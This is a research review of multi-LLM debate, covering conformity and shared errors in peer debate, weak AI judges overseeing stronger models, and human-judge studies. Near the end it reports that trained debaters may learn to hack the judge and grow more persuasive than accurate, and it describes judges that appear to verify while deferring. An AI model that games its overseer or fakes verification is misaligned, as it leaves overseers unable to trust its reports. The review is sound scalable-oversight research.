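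They then compared debate with self-consistency in 980 settings, using five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Self-consistency did at least as well in 93% of the settings. It was significantly better in 57%, while debate was significantly better in 0.5%. Self-consistency led by 42 points with a limit of 1,200 tokens, but by less than one point at 6,000. Current models can work with far more than 6,000 tokens, so the near-tie is more relevant to them. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) present a related theory of why groups on a fixed budget can improve, stop improving or get worse. The factors they consider include information lost in communication and failures shared by similar models.

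Wunderlich and colleagues found a small advantage for debate over self-consistency. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, using up to about 20 times the compute needed for a single answer. A single answer scored 64.3%. Self-consistency peaked at 68.7% with ten samples, and debate peaked at 70.0% with four debaters and two rounds. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so debate's 1.3-point lead might be due to chance. They recommend self-consistency for budgets up to about three times the compute of a single answer. For larger budgets, they found that adding debaters was more reliable than adding rounds, though accuracy fell beyond four debaters.

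Mixture-of-agents did best, at 71.4%. In this method, several models, or several copies of one model, write answers. Another layer of models combines these into new answers, and after a few such layers a final model writes a single answer, with no vote.

The two studies also account for computing resources differently. Wunderlich and colleagues didn't make reading and thinking share one limited window, and they measured resource use by estimated running time. Reading takes relatively little time because a model reads a long prompt in one pass but writes one token at a time. If reading doesn't reduce the room for thinking, Nguyen and colleagues' theory no longer predicts that larger groups will collapse. The disagreement therefore has more to do with how the studies count resources than with how well models argue.

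### Two ways to settle on an error

A group of models can settle on an error through conformity or through a shared misconception. In conformity, a model drops a correct objection because its peers disagree. In a shared misconception, no model had the objection, and each takes the others' agreement as confirmation. The final vote is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ because the objection can be recovered from the models' first answers only in the case of conformity.

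Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, analyse both. They suppose that a model first infers an underlying idea from what it reads, which they call a concept, and then answers accordingly. For the square-root proof, one concept might be that a limit needs an existence proof, and another that sequences of this kind always settle down. After a round of debate, the weight a model gives a concept is proportional to

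(its weight without the other answers) × P(answer 1 | concept) × … × P(answer n | concept),

where P(answer | concept) is how likely the model thinks that answer would be if the concept were the right one.

Suppose a model favours the right concept by 10 to 1, and then reads five answers that are each twice as likely under the wrong one. These answers multiply the odds of the wrong concept by 2⁵ = 32, so the model ends up favouring it by 3.2 to 1. The formula counts the answers as five separate pieces of evidence, even if all five came from the same network and contain the same mistake.

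Estornell and Liu proved three results from this. As the number of identical debaters grows, the chance that another round will change the debaters' favoured concept approaches zero, which the paper calls an echo chamber. As the number of similar answers grows, those answers outweigh both the dissenting answers and the question itself, a "tyranny of the majority". The group's expected final accuracy falls as more debaters share a misconception. Estornell and Liu argue that adding models is unlikely to help because other models probably learned the same misconception from similar training data. The echo-chamber and majority results are limits for very large groups, so they don't measure how strong these effects are among three or five debaters.

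### Correct models that give way

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into ten different groups of three. On common-sense questions, all ten groups were less accurate after two rounds of debate than if they had voted on their first answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, seven of the ten got worse. The accuracy of the group with one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%. On school mathematics, six groups improved and four got worse, with changes between +4.4 and −6.8 points. The mathematics results may be better because models can check each other's arithmetic more easily than each other's common sense, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

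Individual models changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. In one example, GPT-4o-mini had to compare the chance of rolling more than 3 on a die with the chance of rolling two even numbers in a row. It correctly calculated 50% and 25%, a difference of 25 points. After reading the others' answers, it changed the chance of a second even roll from 1/2 to 1/3 and gave 33.33 as its answer. Anyone who knows how dice work can check that this change is wrong, because the first roll doesn't affect the second.

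Wynn and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes models too agreeable. But a group can lose more right answers than it gains even if its models are not especially easy to mislead. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that on the multiple-choice questions, a Qwen debater abandoned a right answer 12.9% of the time and corrected a wrong one 18.9% of the time. At those rates, a debater that starts out 80% accurate loses about 10 percentage points in one round and regains only about 4, because it has many more right answers to lose. If the rates stayed constant, its accuracy would move towards 59%, where gains and losses balance, whatever its starting point. To maintain its accuracy, a strong model would therefore need to abandon right answers at a much lower rate than it corrects wrong ones.

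How often debaters abandon right answers also depends on the model and the task. On GSM-Hard, Ministral debaters did so 70% of the time, compared with 6.9% for Qwen. The Ministral debaters agreed with each other less after debating than after revising alone, so they weren't simply following the majority. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to the long prompts disrupting the model's reasoning.

### Models that confirm each other's errors

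Li, Duan and colleagues read 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer and sorted them by cause. In 65, the models reinforced one another's incorrect assumptions. In another 17, a correct answer appeared during the debate but the final step failed to select it. In the remaining 18, either a correct model adopted a wrong consensus or the debate deteriorated through repetition or formatting problems.

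By this count, shared error causes at least three times as many failures as conformity. This is compatible with Wynn and colleagues' results, because a debater can change to a wrong answer without changing the group's decision, and a group that was wrong from the start would have failed anyway. In many of the cases that make up the 65%, a vote on the first answers would probably have been wrong too, so the figure does not measure the harm debate does. It does suggest that making models less likely to change their answers would fix only a small share of the failures.

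The sorting also required judgment, because a debate in which two models are wrong at first and a third partly agrees could fit either category. Most of the sample came from small models.

A group can also turn a slight individual tendency into a firm consensus. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), Okawa adapts models that physicists use for collective behaviour, in which many small influences can suddenly produce large-scale order. The theory predicts that individual biases stay scattered until conformity passes a threshold, after which the group settles firmly on one of them. The threshold depends on how biased the models are initially and how random their answers are. The change was more gradual in Okawa's experiments, as the theory predicts for small groups, and the same pattern appeared in investment recommendations and AI judging. If the theory is right,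 a group that behaves well in testing could fail after a modest change, such as a prompt that encourages the models to agree.

### Three debaters, one voter

Discussion can also make the final agreement less informative, even when accuracy improves slightly. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of the same model 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgments and safety. They ran the experiment separately with Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In the control condition, called reflection, the copies revised their answers over the same number of rounds as in the discussion condition, but without seeing each other's answers. Any difference between the two conditions therefore comes from the peers' messages and not from the extra rounds of revision.

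For Qwen and Gemma, debate was 1.2 points more accurate after three rounds than a vote on the first answers. For Llama, the gain was 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. But unanimous errors were more common after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

Accuracy and unanimous error can rise together because discussion turns split votes into unanimous ones. For example, three models might vote on 100 questions and agree unanimously on the right answer to 60 and on a wrong answer to 10. They split two to one on the other 30, and the majority is right on half of those. The majority vote is then right on 75 questions, and unanimous votes are right 86% of the time. If every dissenter switches to the majority answer during discussion, the majority vote is still right on 75 questions, but every vote is now unanimous, so unanimous votes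 are right only 75% of the time. The user also loses the 30 split votes, which would have shown where to look more closely.

Batra and colleagues observed something close to this. When groups that had initially split two to one became unanimous, they agreed on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. By the twelfth round, 94% to 99% of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36% under reflection.

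They also calculated the effective number of voters on the questions where the copies had first disagreed. After twelve rounds of debate, three debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, so ρ was between about 0.90 and 0.97. After twelve rounds of reflection, they were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10, so ρ was between about 0.21 and 0.38. A unanimous verdict after a long debate therefore gave little more evidence than one model's opinion. Agreement is better evidence if the votes are recorded before the discussion starts.

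Batra and colleagues also found that, in many cases, debaters that changed their answer had settled on the new one before writing their explanation. The researchers stopped a debater as soon as it had read the other answers, before it wrote any reasoning, and forced it to choose. When a debater went on to change its answer, the forced choice already matched the new answer 65.4% of the time for Qwen, 52.4% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma. Under reflection, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%.

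Two checks on Qwen make this result more convincing. The gap between debate and reflection remained when Batra and colleagues had the model repeat a neutral sentence before choosing, but it shrank from 43 points to under 5 when they inserted the model's reasoning about a different question.

The early decisions could be mere deference, but a model can also assess an argument as it reads, without writing anything down. The arguments did affect Qwen, which moved about twice as far when it saw a peer's reasoning without the final answer as when it saw the answer without the reasoning. The urn model leaves this effect out. The experiment didn't separate good arguments from bad, so the arguments that influenced Qwen may not have been sound.

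Labelling a peer's text as the debater's own earlier answer increased its influence far more than moving it elsewhere in the prompt did. A description of the peer's past record on similar questions also had more influence than a description of its status. With Qwen, a peer described as a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. Labels such as "expert mathematician" can therefore affect a debate's outcome, and a false statement about a model's track record could affect it even more.

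### Remedies and their measured effects

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models overturned a wrong first-round majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Okawa likewise found that groups of different models develop collective bias more gradually. Mixing models improves final accuracy less. Li, Duan and colleagues compared mixed groups with groups made up entirely of the best or the worst available model. In the usual form of peer debate on text questions, the mixed groups scored 72.9%, the same as groups of the best model, while groups of the worst scored 63.6%. Mixing is useful when nobody knows which model is best, but it can also bring in a weak one. In a study by Wynn and colleagues, debate raised the MMLU score of a group of GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral from 57.8% to 63.4%, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%.

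Some debate designs order one model to attack the other's answer. Li, Duan and colleagues tested a version in which two models take opposite sides. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 38.2% on text questions, against 51.0% for a single direct answer. With Qwen2.5-14B, it scored only 1.7 points below the single answer, so part of the problem may be that small models can't tell a forced objection from a real one. Assigning an opponent guarantees that unanimous answers are challenged, but it also subjects correct answers to forced objections.

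Choi and colleagues tested two rules meant to stop debaters from abandoning correct answers. Under the first, a debater keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. Under the second, it adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. After five rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, the rules raised average accuracy from about 71% to 75.2% and 75.8%, respectively, still slightly below the 76.9% achieved by voting without debate. Neither rule can help when the majority is wrong.

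They also tested an ideal rule under which any debater that reached the right answer kept it permanently. Accuracy rose to 82.9%, but the rule can't be used in practice because it requires the answer key. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Even so, the result suggests that debaters often reach a correct answer and then abandon it, and that a reliable way to recognise correct answers would help more than further discussion.

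Estornell and Liu proposed three ways to change what models read between debate rounds. The first passes on only the answers that differ most from each other, and the second only those most relevant to the question. In the third, a model looks for misconceptions in the answers and tries to refute them before the other models read the answers. They report consistent improvements on four tests with GPT, Llama and Mistral models. Selecting for variety keeps a single dissenting answer from being lost among similar ones, but if all five models miss the gap in step 3, there is no different answer to select. Refutation could still work if a model asked to look for misconceptions notices one that it missed when answering.

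Showing each debater fewer answers doesn't seem to be enough to prevent conformity. When Bertalanič and Fortuna reduced the number of peers that a Qwen debater read from nine to two, it still adopted the most common answer on GSM-Hard 69.4% of the time, down from 73.4%. Debate never became more accurate than revising alone. Making the first answers more varied by increasing the randomness of the model's output raised conformity on GSM-Hard by 3.4 points.

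**Weighting by confidence.** Confident answers could count for more if models' confidence were well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied confidence and diversity together and concluded that simple changes can substantially improve debate. But when Bertalanič and Fortuna asked their debaters to state their confidence, they found them extremely overconfident in every condition. Debate also made their stated confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. The debaters saw the most confident peer first and tended to follow it, so a confident but mistaken model had extra influence. Accuracy on earlier questions with known answers is probably a safer basis for weighting, although a model with an excellent record in algebra may still miss a gap in an argument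 about limits.

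## Experiments in which a weaker AI judges the debate

In judged debate, a separate judge decides the answer, so the debaters can't settle a question simply by agreeing with each other. Researchers test this with strong models as debaters and a weaker model as the judge, which stands in for a person supervising a more capable system. They use questions with known answers, so they can compare how often the judge is right after a debate, after a consultancy, and on its own.

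### Hidden texts and open ones

In early experiments, the debaters often had information that was hidden from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when guessing unaided. With stronger judges, accuracy reached 75.6%, compared with 92.5% for a judge that could read the passage.

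*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended debate experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. On most of these tasks the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and its only disadvantage was being a weaker model. Judges still did better with debate than unaided when the text was hidden from them, but the results were mixed when they could see everything.

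A theoretical argument usually resembles the tasks in which nothing is hidden from the judge. The judge can read all five steps of the square-root proof, so a debater who quotes step 3 adds no new information. The debater has to get the judge to understand what is wrong with that step. Very long arguments are an exception, because a judge who won't read the whole argument is in much the same position as one who isn't allowed to. A debater may also know a relevant counterexample that the judge doesn't. But for an argument short enough to read, the results with hidden texts probably overstate how well debate would work.

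### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied tasks in which no information is hidden from the judge. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, answers a question and defends it. A second copy, the critic, reads the answer, decides whether it agrees, and gives reasons. Both can then respond, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the answer is right.

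The code tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid. Alone, the debaters could solve 61% to 74% of the tasks, and the judges 13% to 65%.

Elasky and colleagues also used a fairer form of consultancy, in which the proposer defends the answer it chose instead of one assigned by coin flip. It therefore never has to argue for an answer it rejected, which makes consultancy harder to beat. In another condition, the judge sees only the answer, with no speeches.

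A June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the work, added three pairings on olympiad-style mathematics. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100 for all eight pairings. "One critique" means the judge saw the answer and the critic's opening message but no replies.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
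| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
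| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On three of the five code and logic pairings, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points. On the other two, the difference was indistinguishable from zero, although the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about three to five points.

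Elasky and colleagues count two of the mathematics pairings as further successes, but only the largest Qwen pairing scored higher with debate than when the judge saw the answer alone, by about five points. The gpt-oss judge did about as well without any speeches, and the smallest judge did better without them. Consultancy scored badly in mathematics because the proposer's speeches persuaded judges to accept wrong answers, so debate could beat it without helping the judges much.

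The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles right and wrong answers. For wrong answers, let P be the share of the judge's "wrong" verdicts that are correct, and R the share of wrong answers that it catches. The F1 for wrong answers is 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 37.8, because it never catches a wrong answer.

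A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly divided, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues responded by reporting plain accuracy. Debate still led consultancy on that measure, but by less than under macro-F1. Its lead was 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points on the three successful code and logic pairings, and 2.5 and 5.0 points on the two in mathematics.

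On the successful code and logic pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. This is encouraging for checking arguments, where the main danger is approving a flawed one.

### The two conditions for a useful critic

Models are generally better at checking answers than at producing them. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the tasks but judged 76% to 91% of proposed answers correctly. All five original pairings had this advantage, including the two in which debate failed, so it doesn't predict when debate will help.

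Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic offered what they call a usable advantage, which has two conditions:

- **The critic is the better classifier.** It tells right answers from wrong ones more accurately than the judge does from the answer alone.
- **The judge checks the critic's claims.** It works through an objection for itself and doesn't just summarise what each side said.

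Both conditions held in the three successful pairings, where the judge's score rose to within three points of the critic's. In the other two pairings, neither condition held, because the critic was no better than the judge and the judge checked less when a critic was present. The researchers reviewed transcripts for signs that the judge had reasoned independently. They found such signs in 67% to 82% of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. For the judges in the successful pairings, the figure was 78% to 100% in every format.

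The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the results can't show whether each is necessary. More capable models also tend to meet both. The conditions still make sense as a mechanism, because a judge can't gain from a critic with no more knowledge than its own, or from a good objection that it ignores.

Elasky and colleagues describe a case of each kind. In one programming task, the input gives a number of nodes, n, and a target, s, and the program must build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only targets below n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic took part, it pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case. The judge then worked out the minimum for itself, traced the input n = 3 and s = 3, where the total can't be less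 than 5, and rejected the program. The sequence 3, 7, 47 gives a judge a similar concrete case to check in the square-root proof.

In the other case, a program was correct for every positive n but printed the wrong result for n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The gpt-oss judge made a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0, which did not exist in the code, and confidently dismissed the objection. The verdict looked like careful verification, so a user would have had to read the code to notice the mistake.

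Even the better judges may check less than they appear to. In the June update, the judge in the largest Qwen pairing had a recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. For gpt-oss, the figures were 0.903 and 0.564. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges are probably often accepting the answer of a critic that classifies better than they do, although the prompt tells them to check for themselves. The high rates of checking reported for the better judges cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how much those judges check when a critic misleads them.

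The critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots. A reader suggested that a critic from another family might raise different objections, though a judge might also find it easier to follow the reasoning of a critic from its own family. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were the more likely effect and planned to test critics and judges from different families.

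### How much the judge's own ability matters

Debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge is already good. In the code debates of the largest Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had played both debaters. Debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score after debate hardly changed, at 83.7, but the score after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5.

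The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test of the answer. Removing those instructions also reduced debate's lead over consultancy with the smaller judge, from 14.0 points to 7.3, again because consultancy improved. The original prompt had apparently led the judge to reject good programs, sometimes because of counterexamples based on its own faulty arithmetic. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, debate led by 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

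A stronger model, if available, can usually judge the argument directly, so a critic is most valuable when the judge has to be weaker. Debate was designed for that situation, but a weaker judge is also less able to check what it reads. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested debate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The judge's results improved with its general ability, whereas the debaters' ability made little difference. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the AI judges gained little from debate or became less accurate.

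### One critique instead of a debate

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' main experiment. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict after a single critique as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second consultant, which produced and defended its own answer, was not an adequate substitute for a critique. On code, it raised the score by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing, which could be chance, and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller one. The benefit seems to come from an independent check of the answer, which a second round of advocacy doesn't provide.

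Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had already seen signs of this with debaters assigned to opposite sides. Their judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading speeches by two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches. They suggested that either the debaters weren't really refuting each other or the judge wasn't benefiting from the refutations.

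Rebuttals also had little to correct in Elasky and colleagues' set-up. A reply is most valuable when an objection is mistaken, but these critics rarely invented faults. Their errors were mostly approvals of wrong answers, which left both debaters on the same side. A critic required to attack every answer would raise more false objections, such as the complaint about squaring in step 4 of the square-root proof, and the defender's reply might then matter more. A reader made the related criticism that a critic free to agree is just part of an elaborate grader. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate wasn't adversarial.

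The result doesn't contradict the theorems about longer debates either. Those debates use many rounds to find one small question inside an argument that the judge could never read in full. Here, the critic could read the whole answer and point out the fault immediately. A proof of a few pages is much closer to this case, so one independent critique is a sensible first check that takes little work.

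### Debaters who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the contest with a joint search for the source of a disagreement. Two models start with different answers and then go through up to five rounds:

1. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, meaning the premise or step on which they really differ.
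2. It reconsiders how confident it is in each answer.
3. It keeps its answer or adopts the other model's, and writes a new argument.

The discussion ends early if the debating models agree. A weaker judge then reads the transcript and chooses an answer. If two models disagreed about the square-root proof, their disagreement would depend on whether step 3 needs a proof that the limit exists, and the model that had accepted the proof could concede that it does.

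Jiang and colleagues used 620 multiple-choice questions from three difficult collections, keeping only those on which one model was right and the other wrong. They compared their method with debate between fixed positions and with double consultancy, in which the judge reads separate arguments from the two models. The table shows accuracy averaged over two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. On their own, these judges were right about 20% of the time.

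| Models | Better model alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, but debate scored only about 50%. Choosing between the two answers at random would have scored the same, since one of them was always right. Always choosing the better model's answer would have scored 64.6%, though a user would need to know which model that was. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the judges did better when the models did not interact.

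The advantage also depended on the judge. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three on each collection by their unaided scores. Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. They suggest that a capable judge can learn from an unresolved conflict, while a weak one finds it easier to follow a consensus. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a judge must be good enough to check what it reads.

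However, GPT-4o-mini adopted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it was hardly verifying their consensus. In practice, the method was a peer debate between two models, with the same risk of conformity. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its recorded moves, from wrong to right in 50% and from right to wrong in 36%. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong conclusion an agreement trap. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three collections, about three in five discussions between GPT-4o and Claude must have ended in one, since nearly all reached agreement and the judges were right less than 40% of the time.

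The four models reported nearly as much confidence in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so their stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. Jiang and colleagues converted "high" confidence to 75% and measured its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The four models scored 0.07 to 0.14 when right and 0.41 to 0.55 when wrong.

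Because of how the questions were chosen, the experiment also did not test shared misconceptions. If both models overlook the gap in step 3, they do not disagree, so the procedure never starts.

### Right answers from bad arguments

A faulty answer key can mislead researchers about whether debate works. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results, with debate scoring below consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. On one collection of coding tasks, judges accepted 90% of wrong programs after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answers. The researchers later traced this to faults in the collection, where an automated review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates from a start date to an end date, inclusive. There are ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters produced ten, and the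 judge was marked wrong for agreeing with them.

The opposite problem is more serious for theoretical arguments, because a right answer can hide a bad argument, as in the square-root proof. In one mathematics debate that Elasky and colleagues examined, the proposer had to find the largest possible value of a ratio. It assumed that a sequence falling in a straight line would give the maximum. The critic accepted this crucial assumption without proof, then checked the arithmetic. The final number was right, so the debate would count as a success if graded against an answer key, even though neither model had proved the result.

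To check whether the models had memorised such answers, the researchers collected olympiad problems published within the previous few months. The models still reached correct answers through steps that made no sense. The mathematics scores in the June update therefore measure how well judges recognise correct final answers, and a judge could score well while missing many invalid proofs. Elasky and colleagues propose marking individual steps against a rubric instead, which would come closer to testing the argument.

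The debaters in these experiments also had little opportunity to learn what fools a judge. Khan and colleagues added some pressure to persuade by generating several speeches and choosing the one preferred by a model that, like the judge, couldn't see the text. Debaters assigned the right answer gained more from this than their opponents. In consultancy, those defending wrong answers gained more, and the judge became less accurate. Choosing among a few speeches applies much weaker pressure than training a model over many debates. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the concern that, on questions that are hard to verify, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debaters trained with current methods will learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict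 them.

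## Experiments in which people judge the debate

The AI judges in those experiments stood in for people, who know different things and have different biases. Early tests on people gave mixed results. In two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions correctly. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used questions about a text that only the debaters could read, and their judges were right more often after a debate than after a consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where the judges also could not read the text, people outperformed AI judges under every protocol.

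The debates in these studies were much simpler than those in the theorems. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, Michael and colleagues left out cross-examination. Cross-examination is hard to stage with human debaters because nobody can take a snapshot of a person's mind and question it separately. The agenda also lists a trial of prover-estimator debate with people as future work.

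Readers of an unfamiliar story have no stake in the answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead used claims about COVID-19 and climate change in *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, and compared judges who held mainstream views with sceptics. Debate again did better than consultancy.

### Correcting a mistaken belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied prior beliefs with 507 people, each of whom judged a single debate or consultancy. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2026. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

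Participants first chose between two general claims, such as whether or not anyone has built an aircraft that flies reliably faster than sound. A wrong general belief makes some specific falsehoods easier to believe, such as that the United States gave up on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s because it wasn't viable. The true statement was that the country banned such flights, which held back an existing market. About half the participants began with the wrong general belief. Where the groups were uneven, the researchers randomly dropped some of the larger group's responses to balance them, so that they could count both the mistakes that debate corrected and the correct answers that it overturned.

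In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people, with 19 switching to the right answer and 4 switching away from it. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 switching away from it. Yet their confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a bigger increase than debate produced.

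The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. The 92 people happened to start below chance, and two other groups, who read the same kind of debate before going on to a discussion, gained 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose about ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. That gain is too large to be due to chance, but people were still wrong about four times in ten on questions with only two options.

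In the main condition, accuracy rose more among people who began with the wrong general belief (from 20.0% to 44.4%) than among those who began with the right one (from 61.7% to 70.2%). But most of the first group still chose the false statement after reading a good case against it.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They scored 58.4%, which Carro and colleagues interpret as evidence that corrections carry over to related questions. But with so few people, the score is not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

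### Votes and discussions among people

To study voting, Carro and colleagues collected answers from 216 participants and then sorted them into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate but never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident members' votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. That is a gain of two groups out of 72 each time, which is far too few to recommend weighting votes by confidence.

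The debate accounts for most of this improvement. Individuals in the three conditions that supplied the groups were right 58.6% of the time after the debate. The jury theorem predicts that a majority of three independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, and voting improved accuracy by roughly the predicted amount. When most members of a group began with the wrong general belief, the majority vote was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate.

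Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, 127 people discussed the question in online rooms of two to four for up to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, or one fewer correct answer, while their confidence rose by five points. In another, 105 people each discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, or three more correct answers. There had been some reason to expect a larger improvement, because UK AISI's agenda cited earlier research in which discussion greatly improved a group's accuracy. Strangers who had all just read the same 600 words may have had little new information to share in a short chat.

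### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues also had eight AI models judge the debates. These models already knew many of the facts, so the researchers added versions in which the prompt told the judge to hold the right or the wrong general belief. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after the debate.

| Judge | No belief in the prompt | Right belief in the prompt | Wrong belief in the prompt |
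|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 → 62.8 | 81.0 → 70.0 | 25.2 → 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 → 58.6 | 81.5 → 74.1 | 44.7 → 13.5 |
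| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 → 47.5 | 77.0 → 62.0 | 11.3 → 17.5 |

When the prompt included no belief, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The small models' accuracy also depended heavily on the order of the speeches. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second.

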